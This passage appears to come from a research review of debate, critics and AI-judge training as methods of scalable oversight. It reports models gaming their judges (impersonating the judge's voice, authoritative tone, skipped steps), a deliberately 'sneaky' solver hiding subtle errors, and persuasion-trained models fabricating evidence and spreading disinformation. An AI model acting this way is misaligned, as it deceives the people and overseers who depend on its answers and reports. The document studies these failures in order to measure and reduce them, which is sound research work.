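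One-sided argument can also hurt judges' accuracy without any selection for persuasiveness. In mathematics, judges in all three pairings were worse at classifying solutions after the solver had argued at length for its answer than after seeing the solution alone. On code and logic, the extra argument had mixed effects.

A commenter on the expanded account objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like another grader than an opponent, and the authors accept that their format isn't adversarial. A non-adversarial format may still suit some judges better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two advisers worked through their disagreement together. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with the collaborative format, while two stronger judges did about 3% worse.

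### People and AI judges with prior beliefs

Judges in the reading experiments had no opinion about the story before the advisers began, but on most real questions they would have one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human decisions about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments, then chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers, with no hidden text and no tool for verifying quotations.

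Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not significantly change accuracy (51.3% to 48.8%), but people became more confident.

The difference in final accuracy between the debate and consultancy groups could easily be due to chance. It was 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 7.6, and the percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate and 80 judged a consultancy. The debate group also started below 50%, so if its members had been guessing and were unlucky, they would have improved somewhat just by being asked again. Another group, who read a debate before discussing it with other people, started at 52.0% and reached 63.0% before the discussion. This is some evidence that debate itself helped, although the gain was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

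An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), found a similar result. People judging claims about COVID-19 and climate change were 4 to 10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy. On the COVID-19 claims, debate raised accuracy by up to 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptics who had started out wrong.

For AI judges, Carro and colleagues got mixed results. These are the figures for models that the researchers had not instructed to hold any particular belief:

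| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Most of these judges' training data probably included the facts, so a debate could give them little new information but could still mislead them. This would explain why AI judges gained so much more in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where they could not see the story.

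Carro and colleagues also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true or a false belief about the topic. Consultancy lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75% when the belief was true, and raised it from 11% to 21% when the belief was false. A single adviser, who was right half the time, could shift the judge in either direction. Debate slightly strengthened whichever belief the judge started with. With the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, even though it had plenty of evidence against that belief and an opponent to point it out.

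Both studies test whether a second adviser helps people and models that have their own opinions. Neither study selected arguments for persuasiveness, so they don't show what would happen if both advisers became better at exploiting those opinions.

### Quotations, reluctant liars and stronger optimization

Khan and colleagues tested how much their result relied on verified quotations. When advisers could argue but not use the quotation tool, judges became less accurate in both designs. When advisers could only quote, judges were more accurate than in the main experiment. The free-form arguments therefore helped the side with the wrong answer, while the quotations hindered it. The researchers expect that a debater without verified evidence could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right.

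The human results from Carro and colleagues suggest that debate can help without such a tool, at least when judges have some background knowledge. A small experiment on LessWrong, *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, suggests that letting the judge check only a few statements can make debate less reliable. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated questions about fictional countries, and a third copy judged without having read the descriptions of them. The dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates when the judge could not check any statements against the descriptions, 9.4% with two checks and 5.3% with five. It won none with 20 checks, but there were only 39 of those debates.

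The judge sometimes checked a true statement that had no bearing on the question and then trusted the debater who had made it. At other times it worded a check so strictly that an honest claim came back as false. The 1.9% may depend heavily on the questions, since a model was asked to write the wrong answers and they may have been easy to reject. But the experiment shows that a few verified facts can mislead a judge that chooses poorly which facts to check.

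The advisers in these experiments were also bad at defending wrong answers. Developers had trained them to be honest, and Khan and colleagues noticed that they often conceded. The researchers reduced the problem by changing the prompts and choosing wrong answers that the story made plausible. A model without this tendency could argue the wrong side more strongly in either design. In a consultancy the judge would believe more wrong answers, while in a debate the effect would depend on how well the opponent replied.

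Best-of-N selection is also a limited form of optimization, because it can only pick from arguments the model already produces. With N = 16, no kind of argument can become more than 16 times as common, so a deceptive tactic that appears in one draft in 10,000 would appear in at most about one selected argument in 625. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If the tactic works on the judge, each round of training can make it more common, until the model uses it routinely.

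## Training against an AI judge

Reinforcement learning requires scoring huge numbers of outputs, so researchers often use another language model as the judge, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, expect each generation of models to help judge the next. Many tasks have no automatic check, and a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, too many for people to review quickly.

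Researchers mostly study training against an AI judge on problems whose answers they know but hide from the judge. This lets them measure both approval and correctness throughout training, whereas the 2024 experiment with human raters compared them only at the start and end.

### Persuading with and without an opponent

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained one model to win debates and another to persuade a judge without an opponent, as a consultant. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The models argued over questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset, and the judge could read only the passages they quoted. Each defended the right answer half the time. During training, each model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and the researchers taught it to prefer whichever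 speech left the judge more confident in that side.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments. They did this because the public version agreed with consultants 72% of the time before the consultants had any training in consultancy. The fine-tuning answers much of the objection that consultancy looks bad only because AI judges agree too readily.

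On 433 held-out questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the debaters before this training (p < 0.000001). The debaters had not been given the right answers or rewarded for making the judge accurate.

The consultant also became more persuasive. The judge sided with it 36% of the time at first and about 50% of the time at the end, with no clear change in accuracy. The judge's accuracy averaged 68% over training. If it was 68% at both points, the share of right consultants the judge believed would have risen from 54% to 68%, and the share of wrong ones would have nearly doubled, from 18% to 32%.

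The ceiling on accuracy in consultancy cannot explain this result. That ceiling rises from 86% to 100% as the judge goes from accepting 36% of consultants to accepting 50%, and it falls only above 50%. Accuracy did not rise even though training gave it more room to do so.

After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words, while the consultant's contained 70% fewer, although that drop was barely statistically significant. By the end of training, 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

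Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o. Versions of the debater that did well with one judge also did well with the other (correlation 0.98). The correlation was 0.51 for the consultant, which suggests that the consultant had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

Single-round debates, in which neither side could reply, gave verdicts as accurate as debates with replies, so refuting false claims was not the main way an opponent helped here. When the judge saw two consultants' speeches for opposite answers side by side, it was right 75% of the time, close to the 77% for debate, but training the consultants further did not raise the 75%. Seeing both sides helped the judge at any stage of training, but only the model trained against an opponent became more useful to the judge as it became more persuasive.

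An earlier attempt found no such trend. In Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan described training versions of Claude 2 to write opening arguments about the same stories. The arguments became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy did not depend strongly on how good the debaters were. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% as Radhakrishnan trained the judge on the correct answers, which is possible only when someone knows them.

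### Correctness rises and then falls

The researchers assigned the answers in those experiments, so training could not make the policy more correct. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, chose its own answers to competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

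The judge read each solution eight times, voting each time on whether the final answer was right, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic that read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. If the solver received a reward of 0.75, the critic received 0.25. A third version based the reward on the answer key, to show how much the policy could improve with a perfect judge.

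Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the right ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0.

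Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. The correlation coefficient between its verdicts and correctness is 0.53. If the policy learns to get 24 of the wrong solutions accepted, the coefficient falls to 0.14. The judge's accuracy falls only from 81% to 69%, so accuracy alone would make the damage look smaller.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge became steadily less reliable. The policy's accuracy on new problems rose at first, then fell.

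| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% | Stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Whether training against this judge made the policy more correct therefore depends on when someone measures it. Approval and correctness rose together early in training but later diverged, and a developer without an answer key could not tell when correctness had peaked. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues consider the steadier accuracy under debate more important than its higher peak.

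The coefficient could fall simply because training corrected the obvious mistakes, even if wrong answers became no more persuasive. That could explain some of the early decline, but not the later stage, when the policy was making more mistakes and receiving higher rewards.

### Why the order is usually the same

Early in training, solving the problem seems to be the easiest way to win this judge's approval. Kenton and colleagues tested this by instructing the policy to give wrong final answers. Its accuracy started much lower than the normal policy's, but it came to ignore the instruction during training, and its accuracy peaked at a similar level.

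When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the policy trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than the version trained on the full set. The policy trained on the judge's approval lost less of its reward. The researchers infer that convincing a judge generalizes more easily than solving mathematics problems, because a judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one question to the next, while further gains in correctness require new mathematical skill.

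The tricks the policy learned fit this explanation. It inserted comments in the voice of the judge or the critic, as if someone had already checked the solution. It did this in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

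Most people would notice a solution written to look like its own review, so this result is little evidence of how convincing the wrong answers would be to a human reader. It shows that approval from one kind of evaluator rose more than correctness did, partly through tactics that a simple filter might remove.

A policy can start exploiting its judge while it is still becoming more accurate. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which studied much smaller models, reports that hacking began before the policy's most accurate ten-step stretch in 33 of 42 training runs. A developer who stopped training at the first sign of hacking would usually have lost some correct answers, while one who waited for accuracy to fall would have trained a policy that had already learned to exploit the judge.

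The same paper includes a control in which the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of using the judge's reward. Under the judge's reward, the accuracy of the policies' most likely answers stayed flat. Under the reward for correct answers, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6). A policy with 0.5 billion parameters showed no detectable gain from either reward. The larger policy's lack of progress can therefore be attributed to the judge's reward, but the smaller policy may have been unable to learn much in the time it had.

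In every setup that Kenton and colleagues tried, a policy that trained alone against an AI judge learned to exploit it. They suspect that strong optimization against any fixed judge will lead to exploitation, however capable the judge is. Their experiments support this for the judges and training lengths they used. Having the judge pick the better of two solutions made the policy exploit it faster. Requiring the policy to write short numbered steps, which were meant to be easy to check, made its accuracy peak lower and fall sooner.

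### How much of the improvement came from debate

Debate raised peak accuracy by about 2 points over the policy that trained alone, which was about 45% of the gap between that policy and the one trained on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with a critic, and only one run used the answer key.

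Some of the steadier accuracy and the delay in hacking may come from slower training rather than from the critic. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. At any given step, the solver in a debate had therefore been optimized much less for approval than the solver that trained alone. A solo run at the same lower learning rate would help to separate the two explanations.

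The critic probably contributed something, because the type of exploitation changed as well as its timing. Late in training, solvers in debates still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but unlike the solo policy, they did not use impersonation or similar tricks. The judge also kept working through their solutions step by step.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The policy trained alone exploited this judge sooner, writing phrases such as "The judge is convinced" in its solutions. Adding a critique slowed the decline in the judge's reliability. Letting the solver answer the critique slowed it further, and accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debates with the stronger judge. This extra round had shown no benefit in preliminary runs with the stronger judge.

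The extra arguments were often poor. With the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The solver replied in capital letters and bold type. The judge still became more reliable, possibly because each side's claims gave it something specific to check.

Elasky and colleagues, whose tests of critics did not involve training, found no benefit from replies. When a critic helped, nearly all the improvement came from its first statement, and verdicts with and without the later speeches agreed 94 to 99% of the time. Their judges were better at checking solutions than the weakened Gemini judge, which may be why a second round helped them less. The researchers point out that speeches that don't change verdicts could still be useful in training, which their experiment could not detect.

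These results matter for training mainly because critics helped mostly by reducing how often the judge accepted bad solutions. Accepting a bad solution teaches the policy to produce more like it, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. The size of the benefit depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. For the larger Qwen models on programming problems, a simpler prompt cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3 on a score that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. Adding a second consultant to match the extra computing did not produce the same improvement on those problems.

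### Critics that exploit the judge

Training a critic to win also gives it an incentive to mislead. In their preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques. The critiques grew longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critics soon won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. The main results come from runs that limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The researchers think that without some such restriction, debate training is likely to teach models to exploit the judge.

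The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver must prepare for any possible objection. The critic's instructions made little difference. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious errors, but confirming a solution lowered their reward, so they learned to nitpick in the same way as critics told to attack.

The policy was capable of being a good critic. It learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too noisy to learn from. Either way, a critic that can identify the correct answer cannot always persuade a weaker judge to accept it, so a critic trained to win may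 get more reward from other methods.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment that used a similar design on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate there too, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with baseless criticism, and the judge came to reject many correct solutions. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first and then criticize it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The published curves come from a single run of each design.

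A policy can improve while its judge gets worse because it learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions, which can grow even as verdicts become less accurate. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic reduces these rates to 50% and 10%. If 80% of solutions are right, the judge's accuracy drops from 80% to 58%, but the gap between the two acceptance rates grows from 30 to 40 percentage points. If the critic becomes so effective that the judge rejects everything, the gap disappears and the policy has nothing to learn from. The collapse in Kenton and colleagues' early runs fits that pattern.

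Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest critic because they would discard it after training and keep only the policy's first answer. The critic's statements matter to them only as far as they affect that answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They admit that their critics fell short of this ideal and demanded, in capital letters, that the judge find a "catastrophic" flaw. Word limits can also weaken a critic, since 100 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

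Whether the critic needs training at all is unsettled. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this with best-of-N selection in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 50 solutions to each of 28 hard problems and 50 critiques of each solution, and weaker models judged them. Selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on ARC visual puzzles. Selecting for approval therefore does not raise persuasiveness more than correctness on every task, at least at this modest level of selection.

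In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiment, adding an ordinary critic improved the accuracy of the selected solutions, and picking the most damaging critiques made no detectable further difference. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary training runs that fixed critics did no better than training alone, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. The results may differ because a solver in training has time to discover what a fixed critic misses, while best-of-N selection stops too early for that. Arcadia Alignment's sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critics.

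### Wrong answers that convince other judges

Developers cannot always catch misleading answers by asking a different model. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the arguments the consultant had learned worked less consistently on a second judge. But Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a case where checking with a different model fails.

Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school math problems using its own verdicts. The model answered each problem, a copy of the model judged whether the answer was right, and training made accepted answers more likely. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers that the original judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%.

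The new wrong answers also did better with judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Panel of the Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama judges, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with errors in the arithmetic. Most models favor neat answers, which may be why these transferred better than the consultant's arguments. The two experiments also measured different things, since Arnesen and colleagues combined the right and wrong sides when comparing win rates. Training against the whole panel did not solve Zhou's problem, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

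Accuracy had little chance to improve in this experiment because Zhou deliberately made the policy answer in a format that left no room for reasoning, so that it would stay wrong most of the time. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the answer key instead, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy stopped growing, but accuracy rose by only about 3 points. As in the 2024 reading task, the policy could gain far more by being convincing than by being right. But unlike in that task, the judge could see everything it needed to check the answer.

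When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy started at 84%, and after training the judge's approval rate exceeded the policy's accuracy by only about 9 points. On a set of factual questions where the policy was right 89% of the time, approval stayed slightly below accuracy. Zhou explains this by noting that approval cannot exceed accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong. This limits how much the judge can overestimate the policy as a whole, but each remaining error can still be convincing. After training with reasoning allowed, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

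Zhou's remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's. Telling the judge to rework the problem with the policy's answer visible left the false positive rate at 72%. Making it commit first cut the rate to 1.2%, even though it could still see the policy's answer. With this stricter verdict as the training reward, the false positive rate stayed at zero.

A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. This gives strong protection when the judge can solve nearly every problem, but a developer with such a judge could use its answers directly. Kenton and colleagues' judge, which got a third of the problems wrong, would have offered much less protection. The method also requires answers that the judge can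 match exactly, such as numbers.

### Training the judge as well

All these experiments except Radhakrishnan's kept the judge fixed while the policy trained against it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier OpenAI paper, repeatedly retrained the judge on answers that had fooled it. The experiments used grade-school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family, with a judge usually far smaller than the solver. In each round, the researchers trained a judge to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then trained a solver in two roles. The solver was rewarded for right and convincing solutions in the "helpful" role, and for wrong and convincing ones in the "sneaky" role.

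The sneaky solver fooled the judge at first. Its early wrong solutions contained several obvious errors, while later ones might be sound except for one misreading of the question. With each round, though, it needed more training to find errors that the new judge would accept. This shows that a solver can learn to write subtle errors when training rewards them, but not how often ordinary training would produce them, because this solver was deliberately trained to deceive.

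Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version without roles, in which the solver's only reward was the judge's score. The solver eventually got fewer than 20% of its training problems right, because convincing wrong solutions scored better. Retraining the judge on examples from previous rounds generally delayed this decline, and with some of the larger judges it did not happen within the 8,000 steps of a round. This retraining was possible only because the researchers knew the right answers.

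The researchers then asked people to judge solutions within 45 seconds. Over the rounds, people became better at judging the helpful solver's work and worse at judging the sneaky solver's, so errors that were hard for the small AI judge to catch were also hard for people to catch. The finding about the sneaky solver comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers consider flawed.

Training on correctness alone produced the most accurate solver, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and people became slower and less accurate at judging them. The helpful solver's solutions remained as easy to check as the original model's. It was more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the solver trained only on correctness. A further pilot study found no significant change from round to round in how accurately people judged solutions from the solver trained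 only on the judge's score, even as the AI judges became harder to fool.

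## When persuasion itself is the reward

In the training experiments so far, an AI judge tried to decide whether an answer was right, so the model being trained could win some approval by being right. A seller or campaigner succeeds by changing the audience's mind, and true statements help only if they persuade. Researchers have begun to train models with persuasion as the reward, and the results show what training for approval favours when the score does not depend on truth.

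### A prosecutor rewarded for changing a juror's mind

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors. They used 1,221 cases from the 1674–1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, training on 1,121 and keeping 100 for testing. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether any of it supported a claim.

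The prosecutor saw the evidence list and made three speeches. After each speech, a larger model playing a juror estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The juror started at 50% in the easier version. In the harder version, a "stubborn" juror started at 10% and was told to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments. The reward was the rise in the juror's estimate over the three speeches, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The prosecutor was told to be honest, but honesty did not affect the reward.

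The juror could not see the evidence list and was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, though possibly incomplete. A juror that follows these instructions should believe in an invented witness as readily as a real one. The experiment therefore covers the setting where fabrication is easiest.

After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model raised the stubborn juror's probability by 0.86 on average, up from 0.49 before training. It also went from fabricating about one claim per case to more than six. An 8-billion-parameter model's average effect on the juror rose from 0.37 to the same 0.86. Wei and colleagues counted only specific new facts as fabrications, such as a named person, an object or a date, and excluded exaggerations and unjustified conclusions.

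The juror started at 10% and rose by an average of 86 percentage points to 96%, so it can have ended at 50% or below in at most 8% of cases. Its verdict hardly depended on the case it heard. The study measures whether the prosecutor's claims had support, not whether the defendants were guilty, but a juror that convicts nearly everyone can't be telling the guilty from the innocent.

One case concerned a bag of clothes stolen from a sailor. The trained 4B model told the juror about a handwritten note and surveillance video from a London pub. Neither was on the evidence list, and video surveillance did not exist when the case was tried, before 1913. The model also said the bag had been hidden in a room that only one defendant could enter, although the key was on the outside of the door.

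Training against the stubborn juror led to more fabrication than training against the neutral one. By the end of training, the 4B model fabricated something in nearly every case against the stubborn juror and in 73% of cases against the neutral one. The fabrication also carried over to tasks outside the training, in which the model sold a house or gave nutrition advice.

The AI model that played the juror also did the counting. People who reviewed its verdicts on 30 transcripts agreed with 95% of them. They could see the model's verdict before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement, but the model seems unlikely to have made enough errors to explain a sixfold increase.

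### Honest strategies that also paid

The reward did not require dishonesty. Wei and colleagues searched 8,800 transcripts for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they classed as misaligned, to see which strategies went with larger changes in the juror's belief. Because some cases are easy to win with any strategy, they first subtracted the typical result for each case and for each combination of model and instructions.

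Three misaligned strategies had some of the strongest links to success, and training increased them the most: fabrication, distorting real evidence, and telling the juror what probability to hold. Several acceptable strategies were also associated with larger shifts, including logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point for the juror's judgment). An honest prosecutor would use logical argument, but the "acceptable" label is generous because it also covers time pressure and playing to confirmation bias.

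Wei and colleagues infer that training favoured whichever effective behaviour was easiest to find. The supply of each kind of argument may also matter, since a prosecutor with little evidence soon runs out of sound arguments but can always invent another witness. The correlations don't show that any strategy caused the juror to change its mind, so they can't confirm either explanation.

### Deception or failure to recognize a fabrication

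A model that invents evidence may be able to tell that the claim is unsupported, or it may have lost track of what the evidence list contains. Wei and colleagues call the first deception and the second hallucination. To separate them, they collected 100 fabricated claims each from the start of training, step 50 and step 100, and asked the model from each point whether the claims were facts about the case. One version of the question showed only the case and its evidence. The other replayed the trial up to the moment before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully.

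Claims from late in training were easier to recognize as false, but models from late in training recognized fewer of them. Models also accepted more fabrications during a trial than outside one. Wei and colleagues conclude that fabrication comes from both deception and hallucination.

The evidence for hallucination is weaker than it looks. A model trained to win convictions may answer "true" when playing the prosecutor because that answer helps its case, and the test would count this as a failure to recognize the fabrication. Every claim in the test was also false, so if training made the model more inclined to answer "true", its error rate would rise even if it could still tell real evidence from invented evidence.

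### Which remedies worked

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the prosecutor which strategies it could and could not use. In some runs, they also fine-tuned it on clean examples before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the 4B model on examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, initially cut its use of misaligned strategies by 45%, but much of the benefit disappeared as training on the juror's belief continued. In some transcripts, the model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its private reasoning and then used them in its speech.

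A penalty had a more lasting effect. For each kind of misaligned strategy that the auditing model found in a case, the prosecutor lost 0.3 of its reward. The stubborn juror's belief could rise by at most 0.9, so three kinds were enough to cancel the largest possible gain. The best results came from combining the instructions, the clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini and the penalty:

| Training, with instructions in both cases | Model | Misaligned strategies | Belief shift |
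|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 4B | −57% | +27% |
| Penalty | 8B | −55% | +26% |
| Clean examples and penalty | 4B | −72% | +31% |
| Clean examples and penalty | 8B | −61% | +49% |

Training on belief shift alone had raised the shift by 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model, so adding the penalty lost much of the gain in persuasion. The penalty reduced coercive strategies more than fabrication and distortion. This may be partly because it counted each kind of strategy only once per case, so a prosecutor that had invented one witness could invent more without increasing the penalty.

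After being taught to recognize fabrications, the model did so with almost perfect accuracy, but it used about as many misaligned strategies as before. This is some evidence against hallucination as the main cause, although counting strategies could miss a drop in the number of fabrications per case.

The penalty works by making the score depend on truth again. It needs an auditor who has the evidence list, so a developer can use it only where someone can check the claims.

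### Sales pitches, campaign statements and news posts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, applied a milder form of the same pressure to three kinds of message. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different character descriptions, who read two messages at a time and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

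El and Zou presented the work in 2026 at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Their summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The two halves of each pair use different scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split when the trained model competes with the untrained one. The harms are relative increases, mostly from low starting rates:

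| Setting | Trained model's share of choices | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 56.3% | 2.28% to 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Elections | 54.9% | 5.70% to 6.97% | 22.3% |
| Social media | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% | 188.6% |

Only the social media row describes a single trained model. The sales row combines results from two versions of Llama, and the version that won 56.3% of choices increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. In the elections row, the vote figure comes from Llama and the disinformation figure from Qwen, though Llama's disinformation rose by a similar 26.2%.

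The tests used 1,024 each of products, candidates and articles. With one message for each, the sales increase is about three misleading pitches, which could easily be chance. The election increase is about 13 statements and is also uncertain. The social media increase, from about 17 posts to 49, is too large to dismiss as chance. One of those posts reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article had said at least 78.

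The overall pattern is stronger evidence than most of the individual figures, since harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. But harmful content and success did not always increase together. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Qwen's misleading sales pitches became more common under the simpler method, although its pitches won almost no extra customers. Some of the increase in harmful content may therefore come from fine-tuning itself. A run trained on randomly chosen messages would help show how much.

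These effects are far smaller than those in the courtroom experiment, and the training pressure was also weaker. One round of training on the better message from each pair leaves much less room for new tactics than 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In both experiments, the audience saw only the persuader's message and had no source to check it against.

### Persuasion training tested on people

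Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effect of persuasion training on real people. Their three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, usually talked with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in points between the final ratings of participants who had this conversation and those of a control group who did not.

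The researchers fine-tuned two open models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. As a second method, they used best-of-N selection, in which the model generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and a reward model picked the one it predicted would most change someone's mind. They had trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations. To measure accuracy, they had an AI model with web search rate the factual claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

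| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Selecting the reply predicted to persuade most | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

Selection made the models more persuasive but slightly less accurate, with about one extra inaccurate claim in every 45. Imitation improved accuracy without making the models more persuasive. The loss of accuracy under selection is small, but the models were only modestly optimized, and the reward model had learned from people who could use their own knowledge in the conversation. On commercial models, the same method increased persuasion by only 0.63 points on average.

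The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much it persuaded people. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it more persuasive than seven other prompts did, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this prompt, compared with 78% under the others.

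Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Each conversation would contain about 22 factual claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person would hear roughly three times as many accurate claims as usual and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

The inaccurate claims may not have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest open model to use fabricated information, the share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction changed so few claims. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims gave no detectable advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product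 of making so many claims.

If that explanation is right, the pressure towards falsehood is weaker with people than with the simulated juror, whose belief rose more when the prosecutor fabricated. Selection still lowered accuracy, because a score that measures only persuasion gives no advantage to a model that stops when it runs out of facts.

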